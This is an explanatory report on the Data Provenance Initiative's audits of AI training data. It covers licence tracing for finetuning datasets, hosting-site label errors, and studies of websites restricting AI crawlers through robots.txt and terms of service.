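# The Data Provenance Initiative and its audits of AI training data

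## What the Data Provenance Initiative is and why it audits training data

The Data Provenance Initiative is a collective of volunteer researchers who trace where AI training data comes from and what others may do with it. It developed around the MIT Media Lab and launched publicly in October 2023 with an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets. Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at the lab, led the work with Robert Mahari, who trained in law and computer science. The group has since examined the websites behind large text corpora and the sources of speech and video data.

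The audits address a practical problem: developers may not know who made their training data or what conditions apply to it. A company that wants a language model for a particular job usually starts with a model that has already learned from bulk text, then adjusts it with a smaller set of examples, called a finetuning dataset. Few developers write all of those examples themselves. They download a collection, which is a package of many datasets released together, often under one new licence. The Flan Collection, which Google researchers put together, holds 450 datasets and about 9.8 million examples, according to *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the paper that reported the first audit. Each dataset has people who wrote the text, people who selected and labelled it, and conditions that some of them set. The download page may tell the developer little of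 this beyond a name, a short description and a licence, and sometimes even the licence is missing.

### From web page to collection

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, is one of the easier datasets to trace. Its text comes from Wikipedia articles, which volunteers write and publish under a Creative Commons licence. Anyone may reuse the text if they credit the source and release any adaptation on the same terms. In 2016, researchers at Stanford University took paragraphs from several hundred articles and paid crowd workers, people who do small tasks online, to write more than 100,000 questions about them and mark the words that answered each one. Stanford released the paragraphs, questions and answers as a dataset under a Creative Commons licence with the same two conditions. A dataset licence is the set of conditions that a dataset's creators attach to its use.

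Some years later the Google team reworded SQuAD's entries as instructions for a language model and added them to the Flan Collection. A developer who downloads the collection has to trace the data back through Google, Stanford and the crowd workers to learn that Wikipedia's license conditions may still apply.

Information can get lost at each of these handovers. Someone who packages a collection may put a software licence on the whole repository without making clear whether it covers the code or the data. Mahari and colleagues found this ambiguity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Someone who uploads a copy to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models and datasets, may pick a licence label that the creators never chose. Sometimes nobody states a licence anywhere, and the initiative's annotators record it as "unspecified". In most countries copyright applies even without a notice,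 so a developer who finds no licence cannot assume permission to use the data.

Wikipedia's conditions are generous. Other websites set tighter ones, as do the companies whose AI models generate much of the newer finetuning data. These conditions, called source terms, can conflict with what a later licence appears to allow. Mahari and colleagues give the example of WizardCoder, a code-writing model whose developers licensed it for commercial use although they had trained it on OpenAI output that could not be used commercially.

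Website owners state their terms in two main places. The first is robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers may visit. Crawlers are programs that automatically visit web pages and copy them. An owner can set rules for all crawlers or for particular ones by name, such as "Googlebot", Google's search crawler, or "CCBot", which belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation whose archive of web pages supplies many public training corpora. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Consent in Crisis* that the file has no legal force of its own, but the major search engines follow it. The second place is the terms of service, the agreement that a website offers its users. There an owner can forbid uses such as AI training, not just particular crawlers. Most crawlers ignore the terms of service, though a court might enforce them.

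### Why the record matters before training

Data provenance is the record of a dataset's sources, creators, licences and later changes. The group's definitions vary somewhat in breadth. A policy brief by Longpre, Mahari and Obeng-Marnu (2024) covers only data's origin, source and history of ownership, while Mahari and colleagues also include a dataset's characteristics, such as its languages, tasks and topics. They broadened the record after talking to practitioners, who consider more than the licence when making decisions. A cautious legal team also wants to know where the text came from, whether its creator is a competitor, and how many other developers already use it.

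The timing of the check matters because training is expensive and hard to undo. According to Longpre and colleagues, developers cannot reliably remove data from a trained model. A company that discovers a forbidden source after training can retrain, withdraw the model or accept the legal risk. Mahari and colleagues also mention a model in the MPT family whose developers revised its licence after release.

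Copyright is only one reason to keep such records. Mahari and colleagues also link poor documentation to the exposure of personal information, unintended bias, and the leaking of test questions into training data, which inflates a model's test scores. Provenance records help with some of these problems more than others. A developer who knows that a test and a training set both come from the same Wikipedia articles has reason to suspect that they overlap, but would still have to search the text to find somebody's phone number.

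### The people, the money and the present state

The name is slightly older than the launch. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, 2023) was a poster at a workshop on generative AI and law at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. The full audit followed in October, along with the Data Provenance Explorer, an online tool for filtering datasets by licence and source.

Seventeen people wrote the first paper. They listed eleven institutions, including MIT, Harvard Law School, Carnegie Mellon University, the French research institute Inria, the software company Tidelift and Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere. Techzine's report on the launch counted twelve participants, including Apple, which is not on the paper's list.

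By the 2024 study of websites, the author list had grown to 49 people, divided into four team leads (Longpre, Mahari, Ariel Lee and Campbell Lund), 11 top contributors, 26 contributors and eight advisers. Eleven of the original 17 authors were among them, so the core stayed fairly stable. The Federation of American Scientists' biographical page *Shayne Longpre* describes the collective as having more than 50 volunteers.

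The researchers volunteer their time, and the Mozilla Foundation's Data Futures Lab has supported the initiative. For the web study, though, Longpre and colleagues paid annotators $25 to $30 an hour, which they describe as well above industry standards. They trained the annotators to label thousands of websites by hand, recording details such as paywalls, advertisements and the text of the terms of service.

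Most of the core group has now left the MIT Media Lab, where the project began. The project's page there, *Data Provenance for AI*, lists Longpre, Mahari, William Brannon, Naana Obeng-Marnu and Jad Kabbara as past members. Professor Alex "Sandy" Pentland is the only person listed without that label. Longpre has completed a doctorate and works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, according to MIT Media Lab (2026). Mahari founded Akiva AI, which builds AI tools for legal teams, and is a non-residential fellow at CodeX, a centre at Stanford, according to Stanford Law School's *Robert Mahari*.

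Longpre's move raises a question about independence, since Anthropic is one of the five AI developers whose crawlers the 2024 study tracked. The group has had similar ties before. Sara Hooker, an adviser on that study, had listed Cohere For AI as an affiliation on the first audit, and Cohere is another of the five. The 2024 team committed to publishing all its annotations, which gives outsiders a way to check the work regardless of who employs the researchers. Any new audit of AI companies would still have to address the question of independence openly.

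The collective is still active, though its recent work has moved away from datasets. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a late 2025 study of which open models people download, lists the initiative as an affiliation for five of its nine authors. In 2026 the initiative took part in the AI Observatory, a public platform that Longpre led with Anka Reuel of Stanford. Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that the observatory's researchers pooled 24,521 conversations between people and chatbots, all collected with the users' consent, to check what AI companies publish about how people use their products. The last large audit of training data under the initiative's name appears to be the December 2024 audit of text, speech and video.

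The main outputs, by date:

- **October 2023:** *The Data Provenance Initiative*, the audit of licences and attribution in finetuning datasets, with the Data Provenance Explorer. The journal version, which MIT Media Lab lists on the project's page, came out in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024.
- **March 2024:** *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, on legal protection for outside researchers who test AI models. It is on the same project page, although training data is not its subject.
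- **April 2024:** a position paper on missing infrastructure, by Longpre, in *Data Authenticity, Consent, and Provenance for AI Are All Broken*, and colleagues.
- **June 2024:** the policy brief on data provenance.
- **July 2024:** *Consent in Crisis*, the study of robots.txt files and terms of service.
- **December 2024:** *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, which extended the audits beyond text.
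- **Late 2025:** *Economies of Open Intelligence*, with a public dashboard of model downloads.
- **2026:** the AI Observatory, as one of several participating institutions.

### Other ways to make training data transparent

When the initiative started, the best-known proposals for documenting data relied on creators to describe their own work. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, in which creators answer questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and who will maintain it. Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the same year, concentrate on language, recording which variety a dataset contains and who its speakers and annotators were. Model cards similarly document finished models.

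A dataset's creator can record things in a datasheet that no outsider could reconstruct, but it is hard to get creators to write one. Mahari and colleagues point to two disincentives, the effort required at the scale of modern data collection and the fear of copyright claims, and observe that datasheets have become rarer. Even if every dataset had one, developers would still need a summary, because a model trained on the Flan Collection would come with 450 datasheets. The initiative therefore annotates the datasets itself, using the same categories for each, and the Explorer generates a short combined summary, the Data Provenance Card, for whichever datasets a developer selects. In the slide presentation *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues compare their project with datasheets and two other documentation schemes and summarize the difference as "Actually annotating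 + preparing data!"

The Foundation Model Transparency Index takes another approach, putting pressure on the developers of large models by scoring them on how much they disclose, including about their training data. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, treats such indexes as measures of disclosure practice and the initiative's audits as complementary evidence on licensing, attribution and the shrinking supply of open web data. A low score may embarrass a company into publishing more, but until it does, readers of the index know only that the company hasn't disclosed its data.

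Industry has also begun to write standards. The Data & Trust Alliance, a business group, wrote a set of Data Provenance Standards, which are separate from the initiative despite the similar name. A technical committee at the standards body OASIS is now developing them for use across industries, and Microsoft and Red Hat have joined the committee. If such a standard is widely adopted, new datasets will come with a record of their history. It does much less for the thousands of datasets already in circulation, whose creators may have changed jobs or lost interest. Audits after release are most useful for these datasets, because auditors do not need the creators' cooperation and can compare what a creator wrote in a paper with the label that somebody else put on a hosting site.

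The audits need public data. The first covered 44 collections that anyone can download, and the web study used three open corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The makers of the leading commercial models do not publish their training data, so nobody outside those companies can say how closely it resembles the public collections. Auditors also cannot tell from a licence whether the person who granted it had the right to do so. Mahari and colleagues verified what creators reported about their licences, but they say that determining whether those creators hold any copyright in the data requires a case-by-case analysis.

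The part of the field open to this kind of inspection is also getting smaller. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that models with disclosed, available training data accounted for 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Because these are shares of downloads, some of the fall probably reflects a change in the kinds of models people download. Before late 2022, the popular models were mostly small ones for classifying and searching text and images, from a period when disclosure was normal. Image generators and large chat models came later. The figures also leave out models that companies offer only through their own services, because nobody can download them.

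## Checking dataset licences and tracing them to their sources

For a dataset that anyone can download, an auditor can begin by working out which licence applies. Mahari and colleagues did this for 1,858 finetuning datasets, using a procedure they designed with legal experts. The annotator first gathers every licence reported for the dataset on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code (a site that linked papers to their code and data), in the research paper, and in the collection that includes the dataset. These reports often conflict, so the annotator looks for a licence that the dataset's creators gave to the data and not just to the accompanying code. A licence file in a GitHub repository is not enough unless the repository mentions the licence in connection with the data, and a label on Hugging Face counts only if the dataset's creator put it there.

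The annotator then records whether the licence is a standard one, a custom text, a form through which users request permission, or "unspecified". Finally, the annotator sorts the licence by three conditions that matter to someone training a model: whether anyone may use the data or only academics or non-commercial users, whether users must credit the source, and whether they must release adaptations on the same terms, which is called share-alike. If a dataset has several licences, the annotator records the strictest version of each condition.

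In an example from slides by Mahari and colleagues, three pages describe the licence of one dataset differently. One lists the MIT License, a permissive software licence, another has only the label "open source", and the third lists the data under CC BY-SA, the Creative Commons licence that requires credit and share-alike. The annotator chooses CC BY-SA because it is the only one that refers to the data. A company may use this dataset commercially, but it would miss the share-alike condition if it relied on the MIT label.

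### What the totals count

The totals depend partly on how the team treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid customers to use the output to develop competing models. These terms are a contract, not a copyright licence. Mahari and colleagues count them as a non-commercial licence for simplicity, but acknowledge that they may not bind a third party who downloads the data without having agreed to them. The terms make up 12.3% of the recorded licences, second only to CC BY-SA 4.0 at 15.7%. If the team had not counted them this way, the audit would show fewer restricted datasets. The drop would probably be smaller than 12.3% suggests, because some creators who used OpenAI models also chose a non-commercial licence of their own. Stanford researchers did this for Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples they generated with an OpenAI model.

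Five collections (xP3x, Flan, CommitPackFT and two Tasksource sets) also dominate the sample, supplying 1,711 of the 1,858 datasets, or 92%. Dolly 15k, which had about 10 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, counts as seven datasets, while CommitPackFT, which had about 4,000, counts as 277. The percentages therefore describe the entries in these collections, not the data that developers use most. The team also kept duplicates, so a dataset that appears in several collections can count more than once. Members of the audit team were lead authors on the papers behind at least four of the five big collections. They presumably knew this data well, but it is not a neutral sample of what was available.

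### How far to trust the labels on hosting sites

Mahari and colleagues compared their audit results with the licence labels on three sites. They counted a label as correct if it fell in the same category of permitted use, even if it named a different licence. On Hugging Face, only 35% of the datasets had correct labels by this measure. In a slide headline, the team described the other 65% as having incorrect licences, but most of those labels were blank. The table below, calculated from the paper's comparison, separates missing labels from labels that disagreed with the audit.

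| Site | No label | Labelled | Label agreed with the audit | Label disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1,339 | 519 | 349 (67%) | 170 |
| Hugging Face | 1,289 | 569 | 260 (46%) | 309 |
| Papers with Code | 1,299 | 559 | 478 (86%) | 81 |

The journal version, *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, 2024), reports omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50%. The omission rate ranges from 69% to 72% across the sites. If the error rate means the share of existing labels that disagree with the audit, only Hugging Face exceeds 50%, at 54%. Most existing labels on Papers with Code were correct.

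The 309 disagreements on Hugging Face were of two kinds. In 175 cases, the annotators found no licence for the data. Somebody had attached a label, often by mistaking the code's licence for the data's, and the annotators could not trace it to the dataset's creators. Such a label is unsupported, but the creators may well have been happy with it. In the other 134 cases, the annotators found a licence that fell into a different category from the label.

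The paper also reports that Hugging Face labels were "too permissive" 27% of the time. This rate covers 505 datasets, which again can be broken down from the paper's comparison:

- 217 had no label, and the annotators found a non-commercial or academic-only licence.
- 164 had a label allowing commercial use, and the annotators found no licence.
- 124 had a label less strict than the licence the annotators found.

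A blank is too permissive only if people read it as permission. Mahari and colleagues argue that creators who attach no licence have imposed no conditions, so developers can often treat the data as commercially usable, depending on their country and how much risk they will accept. A cautious lawyer would read a blank as no permission and would not be misled by the 217 blanks. The clearest errors are the remaining 124, about 7% of all the datasets.

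A developer who kept only the datasets that Hugging Face labelled for commercial use would get 462. The annotators confirmed 176 of them, found no licence for 164, and found a restriction on 122. The developer would also miss 677 datasets that have no label but do have a commercial licence. The number of usable datasets missed is therefore far larger than the number included that could cause legal trouble.

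### What commercial developers miss

After the corrections, 46% of the datasets allow commercial use, 23% are non-commercial or academic-only, and 31% remain unspecified. Even the datasets that allow commercial use usually come with conditions. Mahari and colleagues write that 85% of dataset licences require attribution and 30% include share-alike terms, although a figure caption in the same paper gives 73% and 33%. Someone who combines datasets under two different share-alike licences may be unable to comply with both.

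The restricted datasets tend to be more varied than the commercial ones. On average, each covers 3.4 tasks, compared with 1.7, and draws on 4.2 sources, compared with 1.6. They are strongest in creative writing, brainstorming, explanation, logic and mathematics, while commercial datasets lean towards translation, classification and short answers. The restricted datasets also have much longer target texts, the answers that a model learns to produce. These average 103 characters in commercial datasets, but the figure for restricted datasets is uncertain. The paper's table gives 1,581, with a margin of 966, and its text gives 677.

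Much of this difference comes from AI-generated data. AI models wrote text for 45.5% of the restricted datasets and 12.8% of the commercial ones. Their output tends to be long and cover many tasks, and it is subject to the terms of the companies that sell access to the models. The gap would be much smaller for a developer willing to disregard OpenAI's terms.

The evidence that restricted data dominates is weaker for lower-resource languages, those with little text available for training, than for other areas the abstract lists. Commercial datasets cover slightly more languages on average, and the Atlantic-Congo and Afroasiatic families, which include many lower-resource languages, have a large share of permissive data. The shortage of permissive data is clearer for Turkic, Sino-Tibetan and Japonic languages, where more than 35% of datasets are non-commercial.

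Non-commercial and academic-only licences covered 61% of datasets from 2023, against an average of 20% in earlier years, none of which exceeded a third. MIT News' *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models* suggests that academics may have been worried about unintended commercial use. The team also counted OpenAI's terms as a non-commercial licence, which probably raised the 2023 figure in particular, because researchers spent much of that year generating finetuning data with OpenAI's models after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Creators had also become more careful about licensing in general. Only 12% of the 2023 datasets had no licence, compared with roughly 50% to 80% before 2022.

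### Using the Data Provenance Explorer

The Data Provenance Explorer lets people use these annotations to choose datasets. Users select the permitted use they need and can also filter by language, task, topic, text source or creator. They can exclude datasets that contain OpenAI output if they disagree with how the team treats it. Charts show the make-up of the remaining data, which users can download with code from a companion repository.

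The Data Provenance Card for the selected datasets works like a bibliography. It records their creators, papers, hosting pages, sources and licences, along with their languages, tasks, text lengths, formats and dates. If a company selected Dolly 15k and OpenAssistant to build a commercial assistant, the card would show CC BY-SA 3.0 for Dolly and CC BY 4.0 for OpenAssistant. The company would then know that it must credit both and that share-alike applies to Dolly. The card would also show that Dolly is in one language and OpenAssistant in 20. If the company later added a third collection, it could append that collection's card to the first.

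It is unclear whether anyone still updates the Explorer. MIT Media Lab's *Data Provenance Explorers* lists it without a date and says it covers more than 1,800 text finetuning datasets, the same number as at launch. The download and citation counts in the original audit date from September 2023. A developer can still use the Explorer to find candidate datasets, but should check each licence at its source before training, since creators sometimes change their licences.

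### Whether a developer could ignore the licence

A licence matters less if the law lets people use the data without one. In the United States, the fair use exception allows some copying without permission. When deciding whether a use is fair, courts weigh its purpose, the nature of the work, how much of the work the user took, and the effect on the work's market. AI developers commonly rely on this exception when they train on scraped text.

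Mahari and colleagues argue that fair use is less likely to cover datasets built for training. Novelists write for readers, so a company that trains a model on a novel is using it for a new purpose, which helps the company's fair use claim. Crowd workers wrote SQuAD's questions for machine learning, so a company that trains on them has a weaker claim to have transformed them. If fair use does not apply, the company needs permission, and the dataset's licence sets the terms.

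This argument seems sound for a dataset with substantial original writing. It is weaker where the creators added little beyond labels such as "positive" and "negative", because they may have no copyright in those labels. Many creators also give their data away, which makes it harder for them to show that copying damaged a market.

Three rulings by US trial courts in 2025 are relevant to the argument, though none involved a dataset made to train AI. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, judges in California found that training language models on books was highly transformative. Meta won largely because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of market harm. Anthropic won on training but not on the pirated books it had kept in a central library. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a judge in Delaware rejected fair use for Ross, which had used Westlaw's headnotes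 (editors' summaries of points of law) to build a competing legal search tool. Ross's purpose was close to Westlaw's, much as a model developer's purpose is close to that of a training dataset's creators.

The judges also disagreed about licensing fees. The Delaware judge counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, while the California judges refused to treat lost fees for AI training as a relevant harm to authors. Their reasoning makes sense for novels, which have a market outside AI training, but would be much harder to apply to a finetuning dataset, which has little other use. Ross appealed, and trial-court rulings do not bind other courts. These cases give Mahari and colleagues' argument some support but do not test it directly.

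Whether a dataset can legally be used may also depend on the country. The EU has no fair use provision, but it allows data mining under certain conditions, such as lawful access to the material. It also gives database makers separate rights.

### Adding the terms of the original sources

Even a correct licence covers only what the dataset's creators had the right to license. For the 2023 audit, volunteers went through about 500 papers to record where the text came from, with GPT-4 searching for passages they might have missed. Wikipedia was the most common single source, appearing in 14.6% of datasets. Another 7% used web pages that the creators did not identify. Reddit appeared in 6.2% and Twitter in 4%. The team had not yet compared the websites' terms with the dataset licences.

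Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) added a check of source terms in their audit of 3,916 datasets (3,717 text, 95 speech and 104 video). They recorded each dataset's own licence and, separately, the terms of the websites and AI models its data came from. About a quarter to a third of the datasets carried non-commercial licences, depending on the medium. But datasets with a restricted source accounted for 99.8% of text tokens (words or pieces of words), 78.6% of speech hours and 99% of video hours.

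These totals are so high partly because one restricted source makes a whole dataset count as restricted. If a creator takes passages from Wikipedia and adds answers from an OpenAI model, all the tokens count as restricted, including Wikipedia's. The totals also weight datasets by size. Suppose nine speech datasets have 10 hours each and a tenth has 910 hours, including some recordings from YouTube, a restricted source. Only 10% of the datasets have a restricted source, but 91% of the hours count as restricted, however little of the large dataset came from YouTube.

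The actual speech figures show the same effect. Restricted sources affect 78.6% of the hours but only 23.2% of the datasets (22 of 95). One dataset, YODAS, contains about 370,000 of the 775,000 hours. Its creators took the audio from YouTube, whose terms restrict automated downloading, and released it under a Creative Commons licence. Without YODAS, the restricted share would fall to about 59% of the remaining hours, which is still a majority.

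Longpre and colleagues found that YouTube had become the dominant source of both speech and video data. The YODAS dataset alone brings YouTube's share of speech hours to at least 48%. Datasets from websites, social media and AI models have outgrown all other kinds since 2019. A developer avoiding YouTube would have to give up most public video data, whatever licences the datasets carry.

The percentages show that a developer who checks only the dataset licence will usually miss a restriction on the dataset's sources. They do not measure how much of the data is illegal to use, because a website's terms may bind the person who scraped it but not a developer who later downloads the finished dataset. It is also uncertain whether OpenAI's terms bind third parties.

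Tracing the data also shows who makes it. For each language, the 2023 team multiplied the share of a country's population that speaks it by the number of datasets that contain it, then added the results to get the country's score. If 90% of a country's people speak a language found in 100 datasets and 20% speak one found in 50, the country scores 90 plus 10, or 100. English-speaking and Western European countries scored highest. The score does not account for who wrote the text, and the team found that datasets in languages of the Global South almost always drew on North American or European creators and websites. Mahari told MIT News that a Turkish dataset made mostly by people in the United States and China, for example, might contain nothing culturally significant to Turkey.

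For the larger audit, Longpre and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where every country contributes equally, to 1, where a single country contributes everything. They found no significant fall in geographical concentration since 2013. The number of countries and languages had grown, but the established countries had kept adding data as well.

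## Measuring what websites allow AI crawlers to take

Like a licence check, a check of a source's terms shows only what applied at the time. Websites can change their rules at any time, and in 2023 many of the largest did. For *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre and colleagues tracked these changes month by month on about 14,000 websites whose text had been used in AI training data.

### How the study counts a restriction

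The team started from three public corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, all derived from Common Crawl's archive. From each corpus, they took the 2,000 websites that supply the most tokens. The three lists overlap, so this "head sample" contains about 3,950 sites. The team also drew 10,000 sites at random from the 10.1 million that appear in all three corpora. Even this random sample probably leans towards better-known sites, because every site in it had passed three sets of filters.

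For each site, the team searched the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old web pages, for monthly copies of the home page, robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. The annotators covered the whole head sample and 2,000 of the random sites, and also recorded each site's purpose, such as news or e-commerce. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted the terms of service by how far they restrict crawling and AI use. When the researchers checked 100 sites themselves, its labels matched theirs about 89% of the time.

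The rule for robots.txt is easiest to see in a short file:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow:
```

The first two lines bar GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, from every page. The asterisk covers all other crawlers, and the empty "Disallow" line lets them go anywhere. Longpre and colleagues grade a site's rules for each crawler on a seven-step scale, from no robots.txt file to a complete ban. On this site, GPTBot gets the strictest grade and every other crawler gets one of the mildest. They still count the site and all its tokens as restricted, because it fully blocks at least one of the organisations in the study: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. A site that closed half its directories to all crawlers would not count as restricted.

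The best-known results use this rule on different groups of text, or use a different rule altogether:

| Result, April 2024 | Share of what | What counts as restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 5–7% | All tokens in each corpus | robots.txt fully blocks at least one crawler |
| 20–33% | Tokens from the head sample | The same |
| About 45% | All tokens in C4 | Terms of service preclude crawling or AI use |
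| 26.5% | The 2,000 largest websites in a corpus, on average | robots.txt, as above |
| 3.4% | Randomly chosen websites | robots.txt, as above |

The first two rows are consistent because large sites block crawlers far more often than small ones, but small sites supply most of a corpus. For example, a corpus might have 100 tokens from head sites and 900 from the rest. If blocking sites supply 28 of the 100 and 27 of the 900, the restricted share is 28% in the head and 5.5% overall.

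The figure for terms of service is much higher because it includes bans on automated copying, which many sites had long before ChatGPT. Clauses that mention generative AI became common only in 2024. Terms that restrict crawling were already common before the final year of the study, when they rose by a further 26–53% in relative terms.

Journalists sometimes missed these distinctions. 404 Media's *The Backlash Against AI Scraping Is Real and Measurable* reported that about 5% of the 14,000 websites had changed their robots.txt files to block AI crawlers, but the 5% is a share of the tokens in C4.

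These percentages are estimates of how much of the same material a new crawl would lose if it obeyed the rules of April 2024. The existing corpora still contain the text. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, and anyone can still download it. Because a block on any crawler is counted as a loss to every developer, the estimates overstate the loss to any one of them.

### Who blocked whom

Among the large C4 sites, those that blocked OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the tokens. The figure was 13.3% for both Anthropic and Common Crawl, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler, 4.9% for Cohere, 4.1% for Meta and 1.0% for Google's search crawler. Someone building a corpus from Common Crawl, as the makers of all three corpora did, would have lost about half as much of this text as the headline figure suggests.

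Of the sites that blocked at least one organisation in the study, 91.5% blocked OpenAI and only 52.2% blocked Meta. Part of the difference comes from how robots.txt works. An owner who wants to keep out AI companies but stay in search results has to know the name of each company's crawler. Longpre told 404 Media that owners cannot go through hundreds or thousands of crawlers to decide which to block, so they overlook lesser-known companies.

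Some owners also blocked the wrong name. About 4.5% of websites blocked "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web" but not ClaudeBot, the crawler that Anthropic documents. Anthropic told the researchers that the first two names were not its own. The mistake may matter less on sites that also block Common Crawl, because Anthropic's policy was to respect those blocks too. That policy probably explains why Anthropic and Common Crawl have identical figures.

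Restrictions rose most sharply among news sites. Fully restricted sites supplied 3% of news tokens in the head sample in 2023 and nearly 45% a year later. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google announced GPTBot and Google-Extended in the summer and autumn of 2023. Site owners could use these names to refuse AI training. Some publishers had presumably objected earlier but had no straightforward way to refuse, so the timing of the rise partly reflects when the names became available.

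Robots.txt and terms of service often conflict. A publisher may allow non-commercial use in its terms but block a crawler completely in robots.txt, which can't distinguish a university from a company. Longpre and colleagues also report sites with terms against crawling but no robots.txt file (35.1%), and sites with a restrictive robots.txt file but no terms (20.3%). It is unclear what these are percentages of. They can hardly be shares of all the text from large C4 sites, since the same paper found that nearly all those sites had both documents by 2024. So although there is good evidence that these conflicts exist, their extent is uncertain.

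The paper also compares the web sources with what people ask ChatGPT to do. News sites supplied nearly 40% of the tokens from large C4 sites, but fewer than 1% of the sampled conversations concerned news, while over 30% asked for creative writing. The conversations came from WildChat, which was collected through a free chatbot page on Hugging Face, whose visitors may be more technical than most ChatGPT users. GPT-4o classified 1,000 of the conversations, and a check of 50 found that it had got 18% wrong. The authors warn against concluding from the comparison that chatbots compete little with news sites, a conclusion that would help a fair use defence.

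### Whether a signal shows consent

The study's title refers to consent, but its data record what website administrators published. Many websites do not own what they host. A forum's users, for example, hold the copyright in their posts, but the forum decides which crawlers may copy them. In their ethics statement, Longpre and colleagues call website administrators imperfect proxies for copyright holders. They defend using robots.txt and terms of service on the grounds that no tool can trace all web content to its owners.

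Creators may not know that these controls exist. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Many wanted to use it once the researchers had explained it. This makes it hard to treat a missing block as permission, and *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) criticises AI developers for doing so. The initiative's paper states that it makes no claim about whether a missing restriction implies consent, so its "unrestricted" tokens are only those for which the study could detect no objection.

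A website's platform or hosting company can also set a block on the owner's behalf. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026 and matched their opt-outs against the templates of web platforms and hosting companies. Default settings produced 78% of the opt-outs in the Czech Republic, 71% in Slovakia and 15–20% in the other three countries. Most of the Czech and Slovak ones came from Shoptet, a platform for online shops, which apparently added a line to its shops' files refusing AI training in a single release in late summer 2026. Without Shoptet, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. Where owners had to switch on a block themselves, at most 2.1% of a vendor's sites had one.

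This is a serious problem for anyone who counts each website as a separate decision. It probably matters less for the initiative's head sample. Half of those sites are news sites or periodicals, which are more likely to write their own rules, and Shoptet's shops rarely appear on lists of popular sites.

Blocks also affect people the site owner may not have wanted to exclude. Common Crawl's archive supports research in many fields and is reportedly cited in more than 10,000 research articles, but publishers block its crawler because AI companies train on the archive. Sites supplying 3.2% of tokens in the head of C4 blocked the Internet Archive, which supplied the study's historical data. Longpre and colleagues argue that some reasons for blocking, such as wanting to sell the data, may not outweigh the public's interest in studying the web. They leave open which signals crawlers should obey.

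The estimates for terms of service are also much less certain than they appear from the headline figure. The paper's detailed table gives 43.2% for C4, plus or minus 15.2 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 58%. For RefinedWeb, the range is about 23% to 83%. Only 15.7% of the random sites had restrictive terms, which suggests that a few sites with a lot of text strongly influence the estimates. The robots.txt figure for C4 is more precise, at 5.0% plus or minus 1.5 points.

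### The forecast for 2025 and what followed

Longpre and colleagues projected their monthly series forward with SARIMA, a statistical method that extends past trends and seasonal patterns. They expected full robots.txt blocks to cover a further 2–4 percentage points of all tokens by April 2025, and a further 7–11 points in the head sample. Adding these to the 2024 figures gives roughly 7–11% of all tokens and 27–44% of head tokens. They forecast a further 6–10 points for terms of service. The data covered eight years, but the steep rise in robots.txt blocks had lasted less than one year, so there was little evidence about whether it would continue.

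The initiative does not appear to have published a repeat measurement. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest check. It applied the robots.txt rules of January 2025 to FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational text filtered from Common Crawl, which removed 8% of the tokens. This is within the forecast range for all tokens, but the rules dated from three months before the forecast's target date, and the corpus and list of crawlers were different.

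In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) later reported a much higher figure. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens they sampled from before 2024 came from pages that Common Crawl's crawler could no longer visit in August 2025. They sampled only from the million most visited websites, where blocks are more common, and checked individual pages, so they also caught partial blocks. New restrictions may explain some of the difference, but the two results do not show that the restricted share more than doubled in seven months.

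The forecast for large sites is harder to judge. Liu and colleagues followed 51,605 consistently popular sites until October 2024 and found that blocking surged at first, then grew slowly. Some sites had removed their blocks, probably after signing licensing deals. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 25.2% of the thousand most visited sites blocked GPTBot in September 2025, compared with 10.6% of the top million. The 25.2% figure is close to the 26.5% of large sites that blocked at least one crawler in 2024, which doesn't suggest another surge. But the most visited sites don't necessarily have the most text, and a count of GPTBot blocks misses sites that block only other crawlers.

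Restrictions appear to have grown further in 2026. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) covers 8,419 robots.txt files, and Andrews, in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, reports from it that nearly four in ten top sites are closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt. Zyte sells web-scraping services, and its sample is not comparable with the initiative's. Together, these counts make the forecast for all tokens look reasonable but do not confirm the one for head tokens.

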